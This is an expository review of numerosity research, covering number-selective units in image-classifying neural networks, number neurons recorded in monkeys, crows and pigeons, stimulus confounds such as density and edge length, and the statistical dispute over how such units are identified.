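# Number-selective units and numerosity representations in vision networks

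## Numerosity, the cues that vary with it, and the test for a number-selective unit

Numerosity is the number of items in a visible set. It is a property of the scene, so seven birds on a wire have a numerosity of seven whether or not an observer can name the number. People and many other animals can judge numerosity roughly without counting, an ability psychologists call number sense. Some nerve cells in monkey cortex fire most strongly when the animal sees a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported units that behave in much the same way in an artificial neural network they had trained only to name objects in photographs. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in a network whose connections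 they had scrambled at random.

Researchers still dispute whether these units respond to the number of separate objects or to another image property that usually increases with number, such as the density of the items or their total edge length. Most experiments in this field are attempts to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Counting, estimating and reading off density

A system that outputs "twenty" for an image of twenty dots may have counted them, which here means that it picked out each dot separately and tallied it once. Counting takes steps, and children learn it late. According to Nieder (2025) in *The Calculating Brain*, they first recite the number words without knowing what they mean, then learn "one", "two" and "three" one at a time, and only after "four" understand that counting works for any set.

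The system may instead have estimated, producing an approximate quantity for the whole set without counting each item. Estimation is quick, and its errors grow with the number of items.

A network that reports the correct number of dots may also have computed it from density and area. If the dots lie at five per square centimeter and fill a patch of four square centimeters, the product is twenty, which is correct even though nothing in the calculation corresponds to any single dot. People may estimate number this way too. Raphael and Morgan (2016), in *The computation of relative numerosity, size and density*, had observers compare dot numbers in irregularly shaped arrays, and the results were consistent with a computation of number from array size and density. Using density is therefore a candidate explanation of how people estimate number, rather than an alternative to estimating it. Testolin,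 Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, describe psychologists as divided over whether humans have a specialized system for number or work it out from continuous magnitudes.

### Weber's law and subitizing

Estimates of numerosity follow Weber's law, so how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio rather than their difference. Telling 8 dots from 16 is as easy as telling 16 from 32, even though the second gap is twice as large. Formally, $\Delta I / I$ is constant, where $\Delta I$ is the smallest noticeable change from a starting quantity $I$. Someone who can just tell 8 from 10 will therefore need 20 to notice an increase from 16.

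Numbers far apart are easier to tell apart than numbers close together (5 and 9 against 5 and 6), which is called the distance effect. A fixed gap also gets harder to notice as the numbers grow (5 and 6 against 25 and 26), which is called the size effect. People can distinguish numbers with closer ratios as they grow up. By Nieder's account, newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8, five-month-old infants can distinguish numbers in a 1:2 ratio, six-year-olds 5:6, and adults 9:10.

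A logarithmic internal scale, on which 8, 16 and 32 are equally spaced, could produce this behavior. So could a linear scale whose noise grows in proportion to the number. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021) point out in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* that both fit the behavioral data.

Following Weber's law does not establish that a system represents number, because judgments of many continuous quantities follow it too. Lorenzi and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees learned a numerosity discrimination task under a conventional training procedure. Further controls showed that the bees had relied on continuous quantities, and that such behavior can reproduce the usual signatures of number.

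Adults can tell how many items are in a set of up to about four quickly and almost without error. Psychologists call this subitizing, and *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel* reports an error rate below 3%. It is unsettled whether subitizing uses a separate mechanism from estimation. Some researchers think ordinary estimation is so precise at small numbers that its errors vanish, but Nieder cites experiments in which diverting people's attention badly impaired subitizing and hardly changed their estimation of larger sets. A result on sets of one to four may therefore not carry over to sets of twenty, for people or for networks.

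### Why two images never differ in number alone

Four dots with a radius of 10 pixels cover about 1,260 pixels, and eight dots of the same size cover about 2,510, so anything that measures total dark area can pick out the larger set without representing number. Shrinking the eight dots until they cover 1,260 pixels in total removes this cue, but each dot then has half its original area and a radius of about 7 pixels, so dot size distinguishes the two sets. Total edge length also still increases by about 40%. Spacing poses a similar problem. Eight dots are more crowded if they occupy the region that held four, but if they keep the original spacing, they fill a larger region and have a larger convex hull, which is the smallest convex outline around all the dots.

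Leibovich and Henik (2013), in *Magnitude processing in non-symbolic stimuli*, call it "physically impossible" to make two arrays that differ in numerosity and match in everything else. As a compromise, experimenters make several sets of images, hold different cues constant in each, and look for responses that depend on number in every set.

Leibovich and Henik object that this compromise rests on an unstated assumption that the subject relies on a single cue throughout the experiment. A subject that combines several cues, or switches between them, can do well in every set without using number. They cite work by Gebuis and Reynvoet in which continuous properties influenced people's comparisons more as more of these cues became available.

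### The three image sets

Most searches for number-selective units use some version of the images from Nasr and colleagues, who adapted them from experiments on monkeys. The images cover sixteen numerosities, 1 and every even number from 2 to 30. There are three sets, each with seven images per numerosity, for a total of 336 images.

In the standard set, the dots are randomly placed circles whose radii vary slightly around 7 pixels. Total area is not controlled, so it increases with the number of dots, from roughly 150 pixels for one dot to roughly 4,600 for thirty.

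The first control set fixes total dot area at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between pairs of dots at 90 to 100 pixels. A single dot has a radius of about 20 pixels, while each of thirty dots has a radius under 4. The average must include all pairs, because thirty dots each 90 pixels from its nearest neighbor would not fit into an image 224 pixels wide. Holding this average constant keeps the dots spread over a region of about the same size, whatever their number. The usual description of this set is "equal total area and density", but the density that stays equal is the share of the region that dots cover. Dots per unit of area rise with the number of dots, because thirty dots are spread over roughly the same region as two.

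The second control set mixes circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. In images with more than four items, the convex hull around the items is always a pentagon of the same circumference. Four or fewer items cannot mark out a pentagon. Here too the number of items per unit of area rises with numerosity, because more items lie within the same outline.

Other studies use different control sets. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) controls dot size in one set, total area in another and convex hull in a third. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) uses images of one to nine items and holds total area constant in one set and total circumference in another. Its harder sets also vary the items' shapes and areas at random.

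### Networks, layers and units

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. The operations run in stages called layers, each made up of many units. A unit computes one number for each image, called its response. Typically, it multiplies the outputs of some units in the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

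In a convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer. Units at different positions share the same weights, so together they can detect one visual pattern anywhere in the image. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers keep only the strongest response in each small block, which reduces the number of positions. Nasr and colleagues' network has eight convolutional and five pooling layers before its classifier. The last of these layers has 37,632 units, which detect 768 patterns at 49 positions each, and every unit in it indirectly receives input from the entire image.

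Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its answers, here using about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An untrained network still has its random initial weights.

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an alignment stage converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Numerosity information can be present at one stage and degraded at the next, so *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for these models, tracks it through all three stages. The term "vision-language model" is also used more loosely to include CLIP-type models, which only match images to captions.

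### The test for a number-selective unit

Researchers need a rule for deciding which of a network's tens of thousands of units count as selective for number. Nasr and colleagues borrowed theirs from research on nerve cells. They used a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard test for the effects of two factors at once, with numerosity and image set as the factors.

Take one unit. Its 336 responses fall into a grid of sixteen numerosities by three image sets, with seven responses in each of the 48 cells. The seven differ from one another even though number and image set are the same, and this scatter within cells is the yardstick. The test then compares the scatter with the differences between averages. For numerosity the comparison is

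$$F = \frac{21\sum_n (\bar{x}_n - \bar{x})^2 / 15}{\sum (x - \bar{x}_{\text{cell}})^2 / 288}$$

where $x$ is a single response, $\bar{x}_n$ is the unit's average response to numerosity $n$ over 21 images, $\bar{x}$ is its average over all images and $\bar{x}_{\text{cell}}$ is the average of the cell that $x$ belongs to. The 15 is the number of numerosities less one, and the 288 is the number of images less the number of cells. If numerosity made no difference, $F$ would usually come out near 1. From $F$ follows the p-value, the probability of a ratio at least this large by chance alone.

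The same calculation for image set shows whether the unit responds more strongly to one set overall. A third calculation, for the interaction between numerosity and image set, shows whether the shape of the response to number changes from set to set. A unit is number-selective if numerosity has a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the image set nor the interaction does (p > 0.01 for both). Its preferred numerosity is the one that draws the highest average response. Cho and colleagues still used this criterion in November 2026.

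The table gives the average response in each cell for two invented units on a smaller grid of three numerosities, again with seven images per cell. The variance within every cell is 1.

| Unit | Image set | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| A | Equal area and density | 1.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| A | Equal convex hull | 2.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| B | Standard | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
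| B | Equal area and density | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | Equal convex hull | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Unit A's average responses differ across the numerosities (2.0, 5.0 and 3.0; $F = 49$, p far below 0.01). Its averages for the three image sets are nearly identical ($F = 0.02$, p about 0.98), and its response varies with numerosity in nearly the same way in each set ($F = 0.3$, p about 0.9). Unit A therefore passes the test, and its preferred numerosity is 8.

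Unit B follows total dot area, which rises with number in two of the image sets and stays constant in the other. Numerosity has a very large effect on its response ($F = 87$). The effect of image set ($F = 3.1$, $p \approx 0.05$) is not significant at the 0.01 level, so unit B would pass the test if the interaction were not included. Unit B fails because the interaction is significant ($F = 22$, with a very small p-value).

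A unit that responded to the number of items per unit of area would be much harder to rule out. That density increases with numerosity in both control sets, and also in the standard set if measured over the whole image, so such a unit could pass all three parts of the test. The test also has a statistical weakness, because two of its three conditions are met whenever the analysis fails to detect an effect, which happens easily with few images. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) make this weakness their main argument against the 2019 result.

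### Tuned and monotonic responses

Unit A is tuned, meaning that its response peaks at one number and falls off on both sides. A plot of average response against numerosity is called a tuning curve, and for number neurons it is roughly bell-shaped. A neuron that prefers 4 also fires, more weakly, at 3 and 5. The curves get wider as the preferred number grows, and they become symmetrical when numerosity is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as expected from Weber's law.

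A monotonic unit's response only increases or only decreases as numerosity grows. Some papers call these summation units. Nasr and colleagues applied the label to number-selective units that preferred 1 or 30, the two ends of their range, and whose tuning curves fitted a straight line that explained more than half of the variation. Images of up to 30 dots cannot distinguish a unit whose response peaks at 30 from one whose response would keep rising to 50.

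The distinction matters because adding up dark pixels or edges across an image is enough to produce a monotonic response, without separating one object from the next. *Numerosity coding in the brain* (Nieder, 2025) reports that human brain imaging finds monotonic responses in the early visual areas, where they follow the image's contrast pattern more closely than number, and tuned responses only in later areas. A peak at 8 requires more than simple addition, but it doesn't guarantee that the unit responds to number itself, because a unit tuned to an intermediate density will also peak at an intermediate number whenever density and number rise together.

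## Recordings of number neurons in monkeys and other animals

Researchers compare number-selective units in networks with neurons recorded in animals. To record a neuron, an experimenter lowers a thin electrode into the brain until it picks up the electrical pulses of a single cell, then counts the pulses while the animal looks at sets with different numbers of items. Most of the monkeys in these experiments had already learned to judge number, which affects what the recordings can show.

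### Monkeys trained to match numbers

Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the quantity of visual items in the primate prefrontal cortex*, taught two monkeys to compare displays of one to five dots. A monkey gripped a lever and kept its eyes on the center of a screen. The first display appeared for 0.8 seconds, and the second followed after a one-second delay. The monkey had to release the lever if the two numbers were equal and hold on if they differed. Unequal numbers differed by only one, so a rough sense of "few" and "many" would not have been enough.

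The monkeys learned this with standard dots and then did about equally well, without further training, on seven control sets. These included dots of equal total area, dots of equal total circumference, mixed shapes, and dots close together or far apart.

Nieder and colleagues recorded 352 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps hold information in memory. While the first display was visible, 131 of them (37%) fired at a rate that depended on number, and 111 (32%) did so during the delay. In area 7a of the parietal lobe, further back, the firing rate depended on number in only 16 of 222 cells. The type of image also affected 22 of the 131 prefrontal cells, so at most 109 (31%) would pass the full three-part test.

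The close and wide sets test most directly whether such cells follow density. Dots were on average 1.4 degrees of visual angle apart in the close set and 2.5 degrees apart in the wide set, so three dots were packed roughly three times as densely in the close set. A cell that followed local density should respond very differently to the two sets, but the example cell that Nieder and colleagues show responded almost identically. However, they tested each cell with only some of the sets, so a cell that passed the equal-area test may never have been tested for density. Leibovich and Henik's criticism of controlling one cue at a time therefore applies to studies of cells as much as to studies of people.

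The range of one to five was also too short to separate tuned cells from monotonic ones reliably. In 2007, Nieder and Merten's *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* extended the range to 30, using the same sixteen numerosities that Nasr and colleagues later showed to their network. The monkeys had to tell 10 dots from 4, 7, 13 and 16. Of 519 prefrontal cells, 29% were number-selective during the display and 27% during the delay, counting only cells that passed all three parts of the test. Each of the sixteen numbers was the preferred number of at least one cell, and 1 was the most common.

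The tuning curves had nearly constant width and a more symmetrical shape on a logarithmic scale, consistent with Weber's law. Square-root and cube-root scales worked about as well, so the cells' responses support a compressed scale but not specifically a logarithmic one.

Individual cells were nearly three times less precise than the monkeys' choices. Nieder and Merten measured the width of each curve by taking the two numbers at which it drops to half its height and dividing the gap between them by the lower number. The average for the cells was 1.2, which means that a cell that prefers 10 would still respond at half strength to about 7 and 15 dots. The value for the monkeys' choices was 0.42. Nieder and Merten suggest that the most sharply tuned cells, rather than the average cell, limit the monkey's performance.

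### Monkeys never trained on number

Training can make prefrontal cells respond to the categories a task rewards, so months of number matching might have created the number neurons. To test this, Viswanathan and Nieder (2013) recorded from two monkeys that had been trained only to match colors (*Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*). Each display held one to five dots of a single color, and the monkeys matched the colors correctly on at least 97% of trials.

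The two numbers matched whenever the two colors did and differed whenever the colors did, so a monkey could have earned its reward by comparing numbers instead of colors. After the recordings, Viswanathan and Nieder checked for this with displays of black dots, in which number was the only clue. The monkeys scored 44% and 59%, neither significantly different from chance.

Viswanathan and Nieder found that number affected the firing of 32 of 238 cells (13%) in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), at the bottom of a deep fold in the parietal lobe, and 38 of 268 (14%) in prefrontal cortex. When they excluded cells that also responded to the type of image, the share was 10% in each area. Shuffled data gave 1%. Selectivity appeared after a median of 71 milliseconds in VIP and 124 in prefrontal cortex, which suggests that the parietal lobe extracts information about number and passes it to prefrontal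 cortex.

People who think number sense is innate rely on this result. *A generalized sense of number*, for example, cites it alongside evidence that infants less than three days old respond to changes in number. The result shows that number neurons can arise without training on number, but not that they are there from birth. These monkeys had been looking at groups of objects all their lives, and Viswanathan and Nieder themselves suggest that the cells develop from such visual input. Newly hatched chicks have had far less time to learn, and *Numerosity as a visual property* cites number-selective cells in chicks as a sign that the ability may be inborn in vertebrates.

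A more awkward objection is that the cells may not have been tuned at all. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, simulated rising and falling monotonic cells, where $n$ is the number of dots:

$$f_+ = 9.01\log n + 40.20 + \text{noise}, \qquad f_- = -5.34\log n + 54.6 + \text{noise}$$

With natural logarithms, a cell whose response rises with number gains only about 2 units between 4 and 5 dots, while the noise that Chen and Verguts assumed for VIP has a standard deviation of 4. Noise will therefore often make the response highest at 4 or 3, and the analysis then classifies the cell as tuned to that number. Sorting cells by the number that gave their highest response and averaging each group produces a peak at that number, regardless of the cells' true tuning. The simulation also reproduced the surplus of cells that seemed to prefer 1 or 5, and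 tuned-looking curves remained after Chen and Verguts removed those cells.

This shows that the averaged curves from untrained monkeys cannot distinguish tuned cells from noisy monotonic ones. Viswanathan and Nieder do not report whether the peaks of cells that prefer 2, 3 or 4 in one half of the trials recur in the other half, which would be a good check. Nieder and Merten did split their trials, and preferred numbers in the two halves correlated at 0.80. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because cells whose firing only rises or falls with number would also have similar preferred numbers in both halves. Their wider range of numbers provides better evidence of tuning. A rising cell misclassified as preferring 6 should keep firing strongly at 12, 20 and 30, but Nieder and Merten found that firing declined steadily with distance from the preferred number.

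### Monotonic cells in the lateral intraparietal area

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found cells that do appear monotonic in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a neighbor of VIP whose neurons help plan eye movements. They showed monkeys arrays of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots, placing each array inside the recorded cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual field to which that cell responds.

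The monkeys received juice or another fluid for moving their eyes to a target on the opposite side of the screen, and did not have to judge the number. The number did predict the size of the reward, which was small for one "standard" number and larger for all others. Roitman and colleagues changed the standard from block to block, which let them separate the effect of number from that of expected reward.

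Of 57 cells, 35 (61%) responded to number, though at a looser threshold (p < 0.05) than the prefrontal studies used. Thirty of the 35 fired most at 2 or at 32, the two ends of the range. A separate analysis fitted a straight line to the firing of each of the 57 cells and found that firing rose with number in 14 and fell in 17.

For 14 of these cells, Roitman and colleagues mixed image sets with different controls within the same session. Total dot area, dot size and density had no significant effect on firing, and number still improved the prediction of firing when the analysis included these variables and color. This is decent evidence that the obvious cues don't explain the responses, but it comes from two groups of seven cells, and the analysis did not include total edge length. Roitman and colleagues also raise another possible explanation for the cells whose firing fell as number increased.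 If each dot is a place the monkey might look next, the intention to look at any one dot gets weaker as dots are added.

One laboratory may have found peaks and the other slopes because their tasks differed. Nieder and Merten mention a proposal by Verguts that matching favors tuned cells while judging "more or less" favors monotonic ones. But task cannot fully explain the difference if the cells in the color-matching monkeys really were tuned, since those monkeys had no number task either. The location of the dots also differed. The matching experiments showed dots near the center of gaze, where LIP cells tend not to have their receptive fields. Roitman and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why earlier recordings by Nieder and Miller had found only 10 of 77 LIP cells responsive to number, although those 10 were tuned.

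The monotonic and tuned codes could be stages of one process. Suppose one cell fires only for four or more dots and another only for six or fewer. A third cell that needs input from both will fire only for four, five and six, so its response has a peak even though neither input does. Two models that predate the LIP recordings, by Dehaene and Changeux and by Verguts and Fias, build tuned units from monotonic ones in broadly this way.

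Timing fits this account. LIP responses to most neighboring numbers began to differ about 40 milliseconds after the dots appeared, earlier than the medians for VIP and prefrontal cortex, although the laboratories measured this differently, so the comparison is loose. The cells' receptive fields also fit. An LIP cell responds to what falls within its receptive field, whereas *Spatial Neuronal Integration Supports a Global Representation of Visual Numerosity* (Viswanathan and Nieder) reports number selectivity in VIP and prefrontal cells regardless of where their receptive fields lay, and even in cells without one.

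Nieder and Merten argue against a monotonic stage. If cells that prefer 1 were monotonic input cells whose firing falls as number increases, their tuning curves should be shallow and varied, but they were steeper than average. This counts against tuned cells being assembled from monotonic ones within prefrontal cortex, where they recorded, but a monotonic stage could still exist earlier, in another area. None of these studies traced a connection from a monotonic cell to a tuned one, so the two-stage account still rests mainly on models.

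### Birds, people and the empty set

The entopallium, a visual area, may be a first stage of number processing in birds. It sends signals, partly through other areas, to the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), where crows have neurons tuned to particular numbers. Researchers often treat the NCL as the bird counterpart of prefrontal cortex. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded 467 entopallium cells in two pigeons that matched displays of one to five dots. Of these cells, 191 passed the test for number selectivity. They classified 155 as having responses that roughly rose with number and 36 as having responses that roughly fell. The falling cells became selective about 200 milliseconds later than the rising cells.

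Some of these cells responded in steps, such as one rate for 1 and 2 and another for 3 to 5. Firing followed number more closely than the image's contrast pattern, unlike responses in early human visual areas. However, each session controlled only one of density, area and perimeter, and the comparison between pigeon entopallium and crow NCL involves different species as well as different brain areas.

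The table brings together the shares that Viswanathan and Nieder give for monkeys and Wu and colleagues for birds.

| Animal and area | No training on number | Training on number |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey, VIP | 13% | 14% |
| Monkey, prefrontal cortex | 14% | about 30% |
| Crow, NCL | 12% | 18–24% |
| Young chick, NCL | 11% | – |
| Pigeon, entopallium | – | 41% |

Training seems to make more cells number-selective in the monkey's prefrontal cortex and the crow's NCL, but hardly any more in VIP. The figures are only roughly comparable. For example, Wu and colleagues tested for selectivity in a sliding time window, which gives a cell more chances to qualify than a single fixed period.

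In people, the evidence comes from neurosurgical patients. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* (2026) describes recordings from the parietal lobe and the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain, where cells each responded most strongly to one number between one and five. Such recordings, the paper notes, cover only neurological patients and a few brain regions. According to *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, the human cells become less precise at higher numbers in the same way as those of monkeys and crows.

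Monkeys and crows also have cells that fire most when a display contains no items. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) reviews this work and then looks for similar units in a network. The cells fire more to one item than to two, and the animals confuse an empty display with one item more often than with two, so they seem to represent zero next to one on the same scale. This order is weak evidence that the cells respond to number rather than to other visual cues. An empty display also has no dot area or edges, and one dot has less of both than two in images that don't control for them, so a cell that fired less as edge length increased would show the same order.

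### Sequences, sounds and numerals

Showing items one at a time largely removes the cues that vary with number in a picture. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* reports on 376 cells in the NCL of two crows, including cells tuned to one, two, three or four items in a sequence. The example cells kept the same tuning when the experimenters equalized how long each item lasted.

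*A generalized sense of number* describes one group of parietal cells in monkeys that responds to the number of items shown in sequence, another that responds to the number of items shown together, and a third that responds to both. It also cites cells in VIP and prefrontal cortex that respond to the number of sounds as well as the number of dots. Dot density cannot explain a response to sounds, so this is probably the best evidence that some brain cells represent number itself. There is no equivalent test for a classifier that takes in a single still image.

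Sequences, however, contain cues other than number, such as timing. Lorenzi and colleagues describe cells in the midbrain of toads and frogs that fire only after a certain number of sound pulses. They doubt that these cells count, because the cells also need the pulses to arrive at particular intervals, which a test with a single rhythm would not reveal.

In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026), two monkeys saw either one to five dots or a numeral from 1 to 5, waited for a second, and then had to release a handle that many times. While the cue was visible, 8.5% of 247 VIP cells were selective for number regardless of format, and this share rose to 34% during the wait. Neither density nor edge length can explain a cell that responds most to 4 in both formats, because the numeral 4 does not contain four items.

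By then, however, the monkey was preparing four movements, so the cell may have reflected those planned movements rather than the set it had seen. Seidler and colleagues tested how far the codes for seeing and planning a number overlap by training a classifier on the cells' activity during the cue. On new trials, the classifier identified the number 47% of the time from activity during the cue and 32% of the time from activity during the wait, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the code therefore carries over from seeing to planning, but much of it changes.

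### Error trials and inactivation

If a monkey uses its number neurons to judge number, they should respond differently when it makes a mistake. In the 2002 experiment, cells' firing to their preferred number fell on error trials to 85% of its normal level during the display and 72% during the delay. Nieder and Merten found falls to 71% and 70%, respectively. A lapse of attention could also produce this pattern by separately weakening the cells' response and causing the mistake.

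The errors in the handle task are more informative because the monkey could make either too many movements or too few. When a monkey made one movement too many, cells that preferred the number it made fired at 102% of their usual peak, compared with 70% when the monkey correctly made the smaller number. The matching difference for one movement too few was not significant. A classifier could also use activity during the wait to predict, better than chance, whether the monkey was about to make one movement too many or one too few. A lapse of attention alone would not predict the direction of the error. These results link the cells closely to the monkey's answer, though other cells could still be working out the number and passing it to them.

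Experimenters have to interfere with number neurons to find out whether the animal needs them. Viswanathan and Nieder cite work by Sawamura and colleagues in which monkeys became worse at choosing actions by number after part of their posterior parietal cortex was inactivated. However, *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports no special role in discriminating visual number for this sulcus, the fold that contains VIP and LIP. Such inactivation affects number neurons and their neighbors alike, whereas in an artificial network an experimenter can switch off the number-selective units alone.

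## Number-tuned units in an image classifier and the dispute over sample size

Nasr and colleagues looked for a counterpart of number neurons in a network trained only to name objects. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, after which it chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs. They then removed the final classifier, showed the network the 336 dot images and recorded each unit's response in the last remaining layer. Of the 37,632 units in that layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the three-part test for number selectivity.

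The following year, Zhang and Wu repeated the test with more images. The share of units that passed shrank as they added images and eventually reached zero, so they concluded that the network has no number sense. Many other searches for number-selective units use the same test, as do recordings from animals, so the disagreement affects those studies too.

### The units that passed

Every number of dots in the images had units tuned to it, but most selective units preferred small numbers. One dot drew the strongest response from 1,110 units, two dots from 826, four from 494 and six from 374. Together these make up 78% of the selective units. The count fell to 19 units for 22 dots and rose again to 133 for 30 dots.

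Nasr and colleagues averaged the responses of all units with the same preferred number and fitted a Gaussian, the symmetrical bell curve, to each average. On a linear scale, the tuning curves were lopsided, falling more steeply toward smaller numbers than toward larger ones. Gaussians fitted them better, and about equally well, on square-root, cube-root and logarithmic scales. On the linear scale, the curves also got wider as the preferred number grew (r = 0.96), but on the logarithmic scale their width hardly changed (r = 0.20, not significant).

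To test whether the selective units carried enough information to compare numbers, Nasr and colleagues trained a small second network to judge from the units' responses whether two images contained the same number of dots. When the numbers differed, the second image had 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first, as in Nieder and Merten's experiment with monkeys. The second network answered correctly for 81% of new image pairs. Like people and monkeys, it made more mistakes when the numbers were close together or large.

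Nasr and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which implies that half of the pairs matched. Their description could also mean that all five ratios, including 1, were equally common, in which case a network that always answered "different" would have scored 80%. Their performance curves make it unlikely that the second network did this, since it answered "same" most often when the numbers were the same.

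On trials that the second network got wrong, the selective units responded to their preferred number at 91% of the usual strength. Only 0.5% of the units in the last layer qualified as monotonic, compared with 0.9% and 2.3% in the two layers before it. Setting the monotonic units in all three layers to zero had little effect on the share of tuned units or their average tuning curves, and lowered accuracy on the matching task only from 81% to 77%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a network does not need monotonic units to develop tuned ones, contrary to models that build tuned units from monotonic ones.

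### Comparing the units with monkey neurons

Each of these results has a parallel in monkeys, but some of the parallels would probably have appeared whatever the units were responding to.

The share of selective units, for example, is close to the 10% that Viswanathan and Nieder found in monkeys with no training on number, and Nasr and colleagues present this as a point of agreement. They did match the number of images to the monkey experiments. However, a neuron's firing varies even when the same display is repeated, while the network's responses within a condition vary only because the images differ. The test compares every effect with the variation within conditions, so it is not equally strict for neurons and units. The network's share is also further from that in monkeys trained on number, where Nieder and Merten found that 29% of prefrontal cells were selective.

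The preference for small numbers is also weak evidence. In monkeys, too, 1 was the most common preferred number, and the largest numbers were slightly overrepresented while the display was visible. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of test numbers. If the units' true peaks were spread evenly along a logarithmic scale from 1 to 30, about 57% of the units would have 1, 2, 4 or 6 as their nearest test number, because the test numbers are furthest apart at the low end of this scale. A surplus at 30 is also expected, because a unit that would respond most to 40 dots can only show its strongest response at 30.

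The average tuning curves peak at the preferred number because Nasr and colleagues grouped the units by the number that drew their strongest response before averaging. Chen and Verguts showed that this procedure produces number-tuned curves even from noisy monotonic cells. Nasr and colleagues don't report a comparison like Nieder and Merten's, which checked preferred numbers in one half of the trials against the other, although they could have shown the network unlimited new images. The better fit on compressed scales is a real property of the curves, but it isn't evidence that the units respond to number rather than density, since judgments of many continuous quantities also follow Weber's law.

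The weaker responses on error trials are much less informative here than in monkeys. A monkey's choice could depend on cells that nobody recorded, so finding that number neurons respond less before a mistake (about 71% of normal in Nieder and Merten's experiment) connects those cells to the choice. The second network received only the responses of the selective units, so any wrong answer had to come from those responses or from what it had learned to do with them.

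The scarcity of monotonic units depends heavily on how Nasr and colleagues defined them. Of the selective units, 1,243 preferred 1 or 30, the two ends of the range, but only about 190, or 0.5% of the layer, counted as monotonic. The rest were excluded because a straight line explained less than half of the variation in their tuning curves. This is a poor way to recognize a unit whose response only falls. A response proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of dots, decreases at every step from 1 to 30, yet a straight line explains only 46% of its variation over the sixteen test numbers, so Nasr and colleagues would have classified it as tuned.

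Up to 35% of the selective units could therefore be monotonic, and silencing the 190 units left most of these active. It also left active every monotonic unit that had failed the test for number selectivity, for example because its response varied with total dot area. Tuned units in a later layer could still have been built from these. Nasr and colleagues cite in support monkey studies that reported only tuned cells, but Roitman and colleagues had found mostly monotonic cells in the lateral intraparietal area.

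Two results are harder to dismiss. Single units gave similar tuning curves for the three image sets, although dot size, total area and shape differed between the sets. The selective units also supported 81% accuracy on new images, so the information in them was not specific to the 336 images used to select them. For this task, Nasr and colleagues made 4,800 training images and 4,800 test images, or 100 of each for every combination of number and image set.

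Neither result shows that the information is about separate objects. The number of dots per unit of area rises with numerosity in both control sets, and so does total edge length in the equal-area set. One dot with an area of 1,200 pixels has an outline about 123 pixels long, while thirty dots with the same total area have outlines totaling about 673 pixels. In the standard set, total edge length rises from about 44 to about 1,320 pixels. The second network could have matched images quite well by comparing either property. Nasr and colleagues also don't report how well the second network would have done with an equal number of units that had failed the test, so the 81% may not depend specifically on the selective units.

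### Zhang and Wu's retest

Zhang and Wu objected that the 336 images used by Nasr and colleagues, seven for each combination of number and image set, were far too few for a layer of 37,632 units. They kept the network design, the three image sets and the statistical test, but varied the number of images per combination from 5 to 100. About 2% of the units passed the test with 20 images per combination (960 in total), and none passed with 80 (3,840 in total).

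With 30 or 50 images per condition, too few units passed for Zhang and Wu to form proper average tuning curves for most preferred numbers. The curves for 1, 2 and 4 still had recognizable peaks, which they say is worth further research.

Zhang and Wu also ran the original test on an untrained copy of the network, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. With seven images per condition, 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and their average tuning curves again resembled those of monkey neurons. As in the trained network, the share dropped quickly when they added images. They considered it absurd for a network that had learned nothing to have a number sense, and took the result as further proof that the analysis was flawed.

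### Chance alone does not explain 9.6%

The test examines each unit separately, so the comparison between the number of images and the number of units is less damaging than it sounds. Testing more units produces more false positives but does not raise the share of units that pass.

The expected share is easy to work out, though neither paper does so. Suppose that no unit's response depended on number, on image set or on the combination of the two. A unit would pass if it gave a significant result for number by luck (probability 0.01) and no significant result for the other two (0.99 each). If the three results are independent, the probability of passing is

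$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0098$$

or about 370 of the 37,632 units. Nasr and colleagues found 3,601, nearly ten times as many. The three results are not perfectly independent, because all of them use the same scatter within conditions as their yardstick, but this makes little difference with 336 images. The analysis also assumes that responses follow a bell curve, which is wrong for units that often respond with exactly zero. Shuffling the number labels would show the true rate of false positives, and neither paper reports doing this for the network. When Viswanathan and Nieder shuffled their recordings from monkeys, 1% of the cells passed.

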